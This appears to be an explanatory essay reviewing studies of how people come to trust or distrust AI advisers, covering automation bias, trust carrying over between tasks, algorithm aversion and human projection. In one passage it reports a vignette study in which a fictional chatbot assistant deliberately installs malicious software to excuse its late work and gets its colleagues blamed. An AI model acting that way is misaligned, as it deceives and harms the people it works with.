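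People also seem to apply the rule selectively. In a later study by Sundar's group, 291 people in the United States saw simulated social media posts with headlines labeled as fact-checked by an AI system or by humans. McVerry (2026) reports in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* that overall trust was similar. Participants tended to trust AI more to scan for "red flags", such as suspicious wording, and humans more to piece evidence together or interpret a complicated situation.

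The second half of this stereotype, the negative machine heuristic, is the belief that machines lack intuition and the human touch in subjective decisions. This belief gives people a reason to be careful with a chatbot's advice about a settlement. But Maggie Liao and Sundar found that users applied it less when a chatbot was more conversational, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". In McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), Sundar explains that an answer to a person's exact question "seems very tailored". A chatbot's conversational manner can therefore remove a useful doubt without improving its advice.

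### Taking the answer on offer

Automation bias is following an automated aid's advice instead of checking other available evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Participants without the computer did better at the monitoring task. Those who had it made errors of omission, missing events that it failed to point out. They also made errors of commission, following its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct.

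A person asking a chatbot a hard question has no such instruments, but she has some sense of whether she knows the answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice overrides that sense. In five experiments, they gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

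Constantin (2026) reports in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that participants declined to answer 44 percent of the time without AI and 3 percent of the time with it. The rate dropped sharply whether they had asked for the advice or it simply appeared on the screen. With AI, accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent, while confidence nearly doubled. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid for right answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the advice less and said "I don't know" more often, but still far less often than people who had no AI.

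Because the advice was deliberately wrong, these results can't show whether AI helps people on balance. They also don't show that participants trusted the AI because it was a machine. The comparison was with no advice, and a confident answer from a stranger might have had a similar effect. To isolate the effect of the machine's reputation, researchers have to keep the answer the same and change only its apparent source.

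### The same behaviour from a person and a robot

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments comparing how confident people think humans and machines are in their decisions. In the first, 113 participants watched two agents decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. Participants believed that one agent was another person and the other a robot, but both agents' accuracy and response times came from the same human volunteer's data.

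On a scale from 0 to 100, participants put the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. They also rated the robot as more trustworthy. The difference in confidence persisted when the researchers described the machine as a "computer algorithm" and when the task was to say which of two countries had more people. The difference was not significant when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

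In another of the experiments, participants chose an image, saw the choice of a person or an algorithm, and could then change their minds. They were more likely to accept conflicting advice from an algorithm than from a person, although both were equally accurate.

The last experiment suggests where the extra credit comes from. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79 percent of the time and the other 54 percent. The researchers then set both to 65 percent. Participants still thought the formerly better algorithm was more confident, so the earlier records affected how they saw two algorithms that were now equally accurate. This is close to borrowed credibility, except that the record and the new judgments came from the same task. A separate experiment would have to test whether trust also carries over between tasks.

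The main measure was how confident an agent seemed, which differs from how much participants believed it, since people can think an adviser is both confident and wrong. This distinction is missing from some press coverage. Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026) describes the research as showing that users find answers from ChatGPT or Gemini more credible than identical answers from humans, although the experiments did not test either chatbot.

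Results from studies of written messages are more mixed. *AI-generated arguments are persuasive, even when labeled* (2026) describes an experiment in which Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as drug importation or geoengineering. The message was no less persuasive when labeled as written by an expert AI model than when attributed to a human expert or given no source.

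In another experiment, Teng and Zhang asked 433 people to rate eight social media posts on topics such as food safety and heart health. The Debrief reported that an AI label made accurate posts seem less credible and often made false ones seem more credible. This is one result from one format, but it shows that the same cue can cause both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. Averaging the results for true and false posts could have hidden both effects.

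### Moral advice from an unnamed source

A widely reported study seems to show that people treat AI as a moral authority. Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes *The New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

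But Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that the raters did not know which advice came from the AI. So the AI's reputation can't explain the ratings. The raters were responding to the substance of GPT-4o's text, its style or both.

Writing style may matter a good deal. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing the source, and they rated GPT-4's higher than those written by undergraduates. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to GPT-4's writing style. If so, readers again let one quality affect their rating of another, this time within a single text.

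High ratings also don't establish that moral advice is sound. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such comparisons in Scientific American, given how difficult the column's dilemmas are. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researcher Maier similarly cautions about advice that "superficially" appears compelling. Maier's team found that language models had a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, than people did. The models also had a systematic bias between "yes" and "no" answers that people did not share. A reader can't detect either bias from a single well-written reply.

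Meincke and colleagues tested what happens when people do know the source. They used 20 dilemmas from the same column and advice from GPT-4, which had seen one of Appiah's replies as a model for its style. The 642 participants fell into three groups:

| What participants saw | Share of choices that favoured AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
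| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because those groups read the same advice and answered the same question. Naming the sources lowered the AI's figure by about 7 percentage points, so in ethics the AI label reduced the credit people gave the advice. The larger difference between the first two rows is harder to interpret. The first group said whom they would prefer to ask, while the second said which advice was more useful, so the different questions may explain part of the rise.

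*A moral Turing test* found a similar penalty. People agreed more with moral justifications they thought a human had written, whoever had actually written them. They also struggled to tell human justifications from AI ones, and in more complex scenarios they tended to prefer the AI's judgments without realising an AI had made them. Someone can therefore distrust AI moral advice in general but still find it persuasive when they read it.

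People don't always rely more on the adviser they trust more. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, though also more sycophantic. The higher ratings may have been partly deserved, because the chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ measurably among the three groups.

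### Appreciation and aversion

Two well-known lines of research appear to disagree about whether people favour algorithms. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported what they called algorithm appreciation. In one experiment, participants estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their estimates. They moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

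In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found evidence of algorithm aversion, in which people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Some of their participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

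The two results are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and Logg's had not. Logg's participants could therefore trust it as much as they trust algorithms in general. If people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, one error may disappoint them more than the same error from a person. That expectation could produce too much trust before the first error and too little after it.

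Visible mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because Meincke and colleagues' first group preferred a human ethicist in 72.6 percent of cases before seeing any AI advice. A 2025 meta-analysis by Jackson Lu of MIT and colleagues in China explains such preferences by the kind of task. Its more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants in total, each compared preferences for AI and for humans in a specific context. Coders rated how capable AI seemed compared with humans in each context, and how much the task called for personal treatment.

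People preferred AI only when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not need personal treatment. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives these examples:

| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | Preference for AI: predicting a product's sales, dating a painting | Aversion: diagnosing skin cancer, recommending films |
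| **AI seems less capable** | Aversion: running an experiment with human participants | Aversion |

AI has proved at least as good as people at diagnosing skin cancer, according to MIT Sloan, but patients hesitate to rely on it because they want to be treated as individuals. They could therefore reject a more accurate diagnosis for a reason unrelated to accuracy. People can also disagree about whether a task is personal. A recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal work, even though the application is very personal to the applicant.

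This framework fits the studies of ethical advice and perhaps Colombatto and Fleming's emotion task. It is less certain to fit current chatbots. As Meincke and colleagues note, most research on algorithm aversion predates the widespread use of language models, and earlier algorithms often gave only a recommendation. A chatbot discusses the user's circumstances. If its replies feel personal enough, people may no longer see a reason to prefer a human, which would be consistent with Liao and Sundar's results.

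### Which effects depend on the task

Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, compared the effects of the task and of reading about AI's abilities on trust. They asked 280 Italians to imagine using an AI system for insurance, medicine or personal relationships. Beforehand, one group read about AI's performance on language and reasoning tasks, another read about its history, and a control group read a recipe for tiramisu.

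Trust was highest for insurance, lower for medicine and lowest for relationships. Neither text about AI raised trust significantly compared with the tiramisu group. That counts against a simple version of borrowed credibility, in which any reminder of AI's successes makes people trust it more. But the evidence is limited because the systems were imaginary. Most participants had also presumably heard about AI's abilities already, so a short text may have added little to what they believed.

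People therefore credit machines with knowing better only on some subjects. They favour machines for images and population figures, but this preference weakens for emotions, and they prefer other people's judgment on ethics and relationships. On this evidence, the woman with the unpaid wages should be more willing to trust a chatbot to add up what her employer owes her than to tell her whether to settle.

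The halo effect and the tendency to accept a ready answer seem to depend less on the subject. Signs of a halo effect appeared when officers rated cadets and when students rated a lecturer. Skitka's participants deferred to a computer in a simulated cockpit, and Marcoccia's stopped saying "I don't know" in a quiz. Neither tendency requires people to believe that machines are good at the task. A woman who doubts that a machine can understand her dispute might still take its advice because it is fluent, friendly and already on the screen.

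## Does trust earned in one task carry over to the next?

If a chatbot adds up the woman's unpaid wages correctly, she may be more inclined to believe what it tells her about the settlement. Much of the research on this carry-over comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms, where one person monitors several automated aids of varying reliability. Operators have component-specific trust if they judge each aid by its own record, and system-wide trust if they treat the aids as one system, so that the record of one changes their trust in all of them.

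In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people do a tracking task that simulated a drone flight while monitoring two gauges. Each gauge had an automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system rather than keeping a separate estimate for each.

With only two gauges, the worse aid makes up half the system, so its effect on trust in the whole is perhaps unsurprising. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, describe later experiments in which the worse aid made up less of the system. The effect persisted when one of four gauges had an imperfect aid, and when one of eight had an aid that was right only 70 percent of the time. It was stronger when the faulty aid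 gave false alarms than when it missed real problems.

### Oxygen masks and fuel lights

Rice and his colleagues also looked for the effect among ordinary passengers by asking 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped, and the pilot explained that the automation had failed and there was no emergency. Participants then rated their trust in the mask system, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screen at their seat. Those who had read about the mask failure trusted the other devices less, although the story contained no information about them.

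The same thing happened when 120 people imagined a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light and rated its cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. In both surveys, people who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in the devices that had not failed. Age, gender and income did not predict how much trust people lost.

In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice gave the oxygen-mask story to 392 people in the United States and India. In both countries, the failure lowered trust in other devices and in the pilots, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. The participants' emotions helped explain the drop.

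Some of this spread may be reasonable. One airline maintains everything on the aircraft, so a faulty mask system is some evidence of careless maintenance, which could also affect the landing gear. It seems to be weaker evidence about the flight attendants. The surveys can't show whether people lost too much trust, because an imaginary aircraft has no actual reliability to compare with their ratings. Both stories also involved false alarms, the kind of failure that caused a wider loss of trust in the eight-gauge experiment.

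### When distrust stays in one place

Other experiments have found that trust can be specific to one component of a system. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes early studies by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. One subsystem occasionally failed, but participants could lose trust in it without losing trust in the other two.

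In their own experiment, Lopez and his colleagues had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. For some students, one voice handled all four rooms. For the others, each room had its own voice and name. The assistants made no errors in the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living-room automation worked only 60 percent of the time, while the other rooms stayed perfect. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

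| | Before the failures | After the failures |
|---|---|---|
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice: other three rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices: other three rooms | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, only the drop for the living room was statistically significant. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, because one component's failure coincided with a change in trust in all of them. But the change was the opposite of the one in the aircraft studies. The students may have thought better of the reliable rooms because they now had a bad one to compare them with. Since those rooms had never failed, the rise also brought trust closer to their actual reliability.

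The students used the living-room automation less and the other rooms' automation more, and the number of voices made no significant difference. Their reliance followed each room's own record, even though their trust ratings depended on the voices.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that people can track each component's reliability separately when they have the time. In many of the studies that found system-wide trust, participants faced time limits, a hard main task or a second task, whereas the students could work at their own pace and switch the automation off. Experience may also help, since three of the few studies that found component-specific trust ran over several days.

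Making the components look different doesn't seem to be enough to stop trust from spreading between them. In a study by Kluck and colleagues, trust spread among drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Walliser and colleagues gave participants feedback on every component, which helped them tell the good ones from the bad one, but the bad one still lowered trust in the rest.

### One assistant, three tasks

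A chatbot does all its tasks under one name, so users have even fewer cues for judging its reliability on each task separately. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 US adults what appeared to be a single AI assistant for three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. They scripted its answers to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on trips and 90 percent on pictures. The grammar rate was worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time because each sentence was either correct or incorrect. The researchers chose rates that were easy to tell apart and did not intend them as estimates for real chatbots.

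Participants did the tasks in random order, with ten trials of each. At the start of each task, they estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be right, from 0 to 100. On each trial, they chose whether to answer the question themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and gave a new estimate.

Participants' estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher. In a second statistical model, the difference was about 4 points.

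These figures may combine carry-over with people's general expectations of AI. Some people expect more of AI whatever the task, so their estimates would be high at the end of one task and the start of the next even if nothing carried over. When the researchers compared participants only with themselves, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points and was no longer significant. But this comparison probably underestimates the carry-over, because it uses only two starting estimates per person, and someone who happens to begin the second task hopeful will tend to end it hopeful too.

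The random task order allows a clearer test, because chance decided which task a participant had just finished. For every 10 points of the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task, the starting estimate on the next was 0.9 points higher. So someone who had just seen the AI get 90 percent of the picture questions right would start about 5 points higher than someone who had seen it get 30 percent of the grammar questions right. Some trust seems to carry over, though 5 points is modest for a 60-point difference in accuracy. The low score always came from the grammar task, so something else about that task could also have affected the estimates.

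### Learning at half speed

Participants also learned slowly within each task. Biswas and colleagues compared them with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For an AI whose answers are either right or wrong, the rule takes this form:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) ÷ (strength of starting belief + number of answers seen)

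The outcome is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The strength of a belief is the number of past answers it is equivalent to. To estimate this strength, the researchers asked participants what they would believe if the next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong.

Suppose someone's belief starts at 80 with a strength of 10, as if she had already seen the AI give eight right answers and two wrong ones. If the first answer is wrong, Bayes' rule lowers her belief by 80 ÷ 11, or about 7 points. Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule implies. Since the researchers derived the strength of each belief from participants' own predictions, people were roughly half as responsive as they had expected to be.

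Slow learning makes a mistaken starting belief last longer. If the AI in this example gets three of its first ten answers right, her estimate of its accuracy should fall from 80 to 55 percent under Bayes' rule. If she learned at the speed Biswas and colleagues measured, she would start the next task with an estimate of about 67 percent, more than twice the AI's actual accuracy of 30 percent.

Participants had good conditions for learning, because they saw the correct answer after every trial. The woman with the settlement offer won't see a correct answer, so she may never revise the belief about the chatbot that she formed from its arithmetic.

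### Would a rational user start afresh?

Biswas and colleagues treat all carry-over of trust as irrational. In their benchmark, a rational user's starting belief about how well an AI will do on an unrelated task doesn't depend on how the last task went. This is right only if the AI's performance on one task is no evidence about its performance on the other.

Among real models, a good score on one task is usually evidence of a good score on another. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests in different categories. If the scores on two such tests are equally spread out, a model that scores 10 points above average on one would be predicted to score nearly 7 points above average on the other. By that standard, participants who carried over 3 points in every 10 were cautious. The right figure is lower for someone choosing among current models of similar ability, and for a task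 unlike any that developers have tested, so 3 points could be too little or too much, depending on the tasks.

In this experiment, carrying trust over was a mistake. The assistant did one task at each level of accuracy, so if it scored 90 percent on one task, it would score 60 or 30 percent on the next. But participants had no way of knowing this. The experiment is good evidence that people carry some trust from task to task, but much weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so.

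A more serious problem is that participants barely distinguished between the tasks. Among people who had ended the previous task with the same belief, average starting estimates for grammar, trips and pictures were within 3 points of one another, although the AI's accuracy on these tasks differed by up to 60 points. Participants had little information, but so have many people who ask a chatbot a new kind of question. They may carry over a sensible share of their trust and still be badly wrong because the new task is much harder.

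A belief 10 points higher was also associated with about 20 percent higher odds that a participant would let the AI answer. If that relationship is causal, the 3 points that carry over from a 10-point difference would raise the odds by only about 6 percent. Participants who were more confident in their own ability let the AI answer fewer questions.

### General trust in machines

The result closest to borrowing credibility from other machines came from a questionnaire participants completed before the tasks, which measured how inclined they were to trust automation in general on a five-point scale. Each extra point was associated with initially expecting the AI to be right 8.4 percentage points more often. The difference was still 7.3 percentage points after the researchers controlled for AI literacy and how much participants liked demanding thought.

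General trust in automation also predicted reliance. Among participants who gave the same estimate of the AI's accuracy, each extra point on the trust scale was associated with about a third higher odds of letting the AI answer. A trusting attitude towards automation may therefore affect whether people rely on an AI, separately from how accurate they think it is.

These results are correlations, so they don't show where the general trust came from. Years of good service from satnavs and cash machines may have made some participants trusting, which would be a clear case of borrowed credibility. But others may have been thinking of chatbots when they answered the questionnaire, or may give high ratings to everything. To find out, researchers would have to vary people's experience of an unrelated machine and then measure how much they trust an AI.

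Participants with higher AI literacy also had higher starting beliefs, by about 2.3 points for each point on the literacy scale. Their optimism wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the assistant was right 60 percent of the time overall. But AI literacy did not reliably predict how often participants let the assistant answer.

### How one AI's failure affects the others

Distrust can also spread between AI systems that have different makers and do different jobs. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on government uses of AI such as allocating benefits and enforcing the law. Participants generalised more broadly from an AI system's failure than from a human's. They saw algorithms as more alike than people.

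Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same difference in the four experiments of *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. They trace it to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. If people expect a human to learn from a mistake and an AI to repeat it, they will see the AI's mistake as stronger evidence of how it will perform in the future.

People have some reason to generalise more from an AI's failure than from a person's. A clerk's mistake is weak evidence about other clerks, but thousands of offices may use the same AI model, and a fault in it can affect all of them. The inference is weaker when the systems use different models, and weaker still when they have little in common beyond being called AI.

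One assistant's immoral act can also make people expect worse of others like it. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to blame the damage for its late work, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated how likely such assistants in general were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The bad act raised the average from 2.7 to 3.9 for chatbot assistants and from 2.7 to 3.5 for human ones. The two increases did not differ significantly.

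In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal and the questions were about AIs or humans in general. Reading about a bad AI raised the rating for AIs from 2.5 to 3.6, while reading about a bad human barely changed the rating for humans (4.2 compared with 4.1), a difference the paper's title calls a double standard.

The contrast may have more to do with experience than with prejudice. Everyone has met many people, so one more dishonest human assistant should hardly change anyone's view of humanity. Most participants had much less experience with AIs, so a single example can reasonably count for more. In the first experiment, where the human group was as narrow as the AI group, distrust spread to both. Even after reading about the bad AI, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally. Manoli and colleagues measured judgments of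 moral character, and people who doubt a chatbot's motives may still trust its arithmetic.

There is less evidence that one algorithm's poor performance makes people unwilling to use others. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) designed a survey experiment to test this. According to Biswas and colleagues, the experiment showed that one algorithm's poor results made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

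### Does failure spread further than success?

Most of these experiments can't show whether earned trust carries over, because they tested only failures or bad acts. Rice and his colleagues compared a device that failed with one that worked as usual. Longoni, Dai and their colleagues compared an AI's failures with a human's, and Manoli's group compared a bad act with a neutral one. None tested whether an AI's unusual success or unusually good deed makes people think better of other AIs.

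Biswas and colleagues included good and bad performances but estimated a single rate of carry-over for both. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reports that people infer too much from some of an AI's successes and some of its failures, depending on how hard the task would be for a person.

A failure could affect trust in other systems more than a success does, even if nobody were biased. Suppose a passenger believes that an aircraft system works 95 percent of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on 20 past uses. By Bayes' rule, one more success raises her estimate by about 0.2 percentage points, while one failure lowers it by about 4.5. The failure counts for 19 times as much because she expected the success. If she carries the same share of each change over to other systems, the failure will lower her trust in them far more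 than the success will raise it.

The same rule works the other way for someone who expects little. If the woman thinks a chatbot gets 10 percent of legal questions right, and holds that belief just as strongly, one wrong answer lowers the figure by about 0.5 points and one right answer raises it by about 4.3. A lucky right answer about a filing deadline could then raise her trust in its settlement advice more than a wrong one would lower it. To show that people have a real bias towards letting failures carry over more than successes, an experiment would have to compare equally surprising failures and successes.

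## What do people conclude when an AI does something hard?

How much a success or failure surprises people depends partly on how hard they think the task is. For example, an adult who can't add two and two is more surprising than one who can. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge AI in much the same way because they assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection.

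### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux start with what they call the ability model, which describes how people judge one another. It gives each person a single level of ability within a domain, such as mathematics, and each task a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success is therefore stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy. Most modern standardised tests use models of this kind to estimate students' proficiency.

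In an invented example, a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong solvers get 99 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones right, while weak solvers get 90 percent and 10 percent. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| What the solver has done | Chance that the solver is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 35% |
| Solved an easy problem | 52% | 36% |
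| Solved a hard problem | 86% | 53% |
| Failed a hard problem | 31% | 25% |
| Failed an easy problem | 9% | 15% |

Nearly everyone can solve an easy problem, so success provides almost no evidence about a solver's ability. Failure provides far more, because weak solvers fail easy problems ten times as often as strong ones.

To apply this reasoning to an AI, people need to know which tasks are hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that they use human difficulty as a stand-in:

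perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly someone projects. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that people start from human difficulty and adjust it using the rough information they have about the AI. The less reliable that information is, the closer λ is to 1.

Projection misleads people when an AI's strengths do not match what humans find easy or hard. If an AI fails easy and hard problems equally often, failing an easy one is no sign that it will do badly on the hard ones. But Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias. Someone who knows little about an AI needs some initial basis for judging it, and learning its record separately for every task could take much longer.

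### Judging ChatGPT like a strong student

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 percent of the problems, compared with 67 percent for the average adult. But it missed about a fifth of them at every level of difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for humans did not predict whether ChatGPT would miss it.

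In the belief study, 222 people judged a randomly chosen human and 911 judged ChatGPT. Each participant tried ten problems and estimated the chance that the human or ChatGPT had solved each one, with a bonus for accuracy. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of adults who failed a problem, estimates fell by about 6.6 points for the human and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

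The drop may have been smaller for ChatGPT because people thought of it as someone who is very good at maths, not because they project only partly. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the human, estimates for the human fell with difficulty at almost the same rate as estimates for ChatGPT.

Dreyfuss and Raux then showed participants how the human or ChatGPT had done on one problem and asked for a new estimate on another. For every 10 points of added difficulty in the problem shown, a success by ChatGPT raised estimates by about 1.6 points more, and a failure lowered them by about 0.8 points less. Both results fit the ability model.

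Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge another possible explanation. The problem participants had to predict was always hard, so they may have given more weight to a success on a hard problem because the two were alike. This would also explain why difficulty mattered less after failures.

### Why adoption becomes all or nothing

Suppose people solve 78 percent of easy problems and 23 percent of hard ones, while an AI solves 66 percent of each. A manager does best by giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. With equal numbers of each, 72 percent of the answers will be right, compared with 66 percent if the AI does everything and about 51 percent if people do.

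A manager who projects fully can't settle on this arrangement. If she tries the AI on the hard problems, she sees it do far better than people and concludes that it has more ability. In the ability model, a more able solver does at least as well on every task, so she gives it the easy problems too. It misses a third of them, but she still tries to explain all its results with one level of ability. Since the AI is better overall, she keeps using it for everything. If it had been much worse on the easy problems, she might have stopped using it altogether, despite its better results on the hard ones.

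Dreyfuss and Raux prove that using AI for only one of the two kinds of task is never a stable choice for a manager who projects fully. Using it for nothing is always stable, because a manager who never tries the AI never sees evidence that would change her mind. In an extension where the technology improves over time, a manager who projects fully adopts it too late and then uses it for too much.

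They tested this experimentally with the same success rates. In 60 practice rounds, half with easy problems and half with hard ones, participants gave each problem to a human or the AI, then learned whether their choice had succeeded. They then made one final decision about who would solve ten more problems of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan and had a human-like logo, and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was a "black box" with no human features.

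| Final decision | Human-like AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

Most participants in both groups made the best choice, so full projection describes some people at most. But the difference between the groups fits the theory that a human-like presentation makes people project more. After 60 rounds of practice, a third of the people who used Morgan still gave it the problems that humans were better at. This mistake lost them only about one right answer in 20.

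The evidence that a plain presentation improves decisions is weaker than the table suggests. An earlier sample of 309 people also gave everything to the black box less often than to Morgan, but they didn't make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of them misjudged which problems people find hard. The best choice became more common only in the second sample, for which Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school".

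### Odd mistakes cost more trust

Some mistakes are easier to forgive than others. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, gives answers that humans have checked, but it sometimes answers a different question from the one asked. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while an answer about the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger.

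Dreyfuss and Raux found pairs of real conversations like these. In each pair, parents had rated the two answers about equally useless but considered one a much more reasonable mistake than the other. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable mistakes for half the participants and odd ones for the rest.

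The odd mistakes reduced trust 75 percent more than the reasonable ones did, and reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80 percent more. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49 percent chose Dewey, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen odd ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3 percent of the second (about 6) used Dewey. These numbers are so small that the effect on actual use is uncertain.

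Both kinds of mistake came from the same chatbot, Dewey, so participants who saw the odd ones had no better reason to give up on it than those who saw the other kind. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful. If people were choosing between two chatbots, odd mistakes might be a fair warning about the one that made them, but the experiment didn't test this.

Forgiving a reasonable mistake also has risks. Suppose the woman with the unpaid wages asks a chatbot for the deadline to file her claim, and it gives her tips for writing a CV. She may stop using it, but she won't be misled. If it gives her the deadline for a different kind of claim, she may trust the answer and file too late.

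### Where the inference stops

People don't treat every success as evidence about everything else. In a survey for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then could revise their estimate after seeing how it had answered a different question. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, medicine, mathematics and logic puzzles.

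Vafa and colleagues found that for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate at all. Dreyfuss and Raux summarise this as people generalising from maths to physics but not to literature. Vafa and colleagues give a similar example, with physics, elementary maths and Japanese literature, but only to illustrate the idea.

This finding limits any halo effect. An AI that impresses people in one subject may gain credit only in subjects that seem related. The finding fits the ability model if people think of an AI as having several abilities, some more closely linked than others. It seems to conflict with Biswas and colleagues' experiment, in which some trust carried over between grammar, trip planning and pictures. But their participants saw ten answers on each task, and one answer may be too little to change anyone's mind about another subject.

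To find enough cases where people's beliefs changed, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs of questions would produce a change. According to BERT's predictions, a wrong answer is more likely than a right one to change what people believe. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour probably won't affect people's estimate of the AI's chances on a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer may well lower it. The ability model predicts this pattern for easy tasks.

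### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how a more capable model can produce worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind, so it is at least as good as the first at everything. Suppose users correctly see that the first model can do only arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do all maths. If they have 100 questions of each type, they give the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. They give the second model all 300 questions, and it gets the 100 on single-variable calculus wrong.

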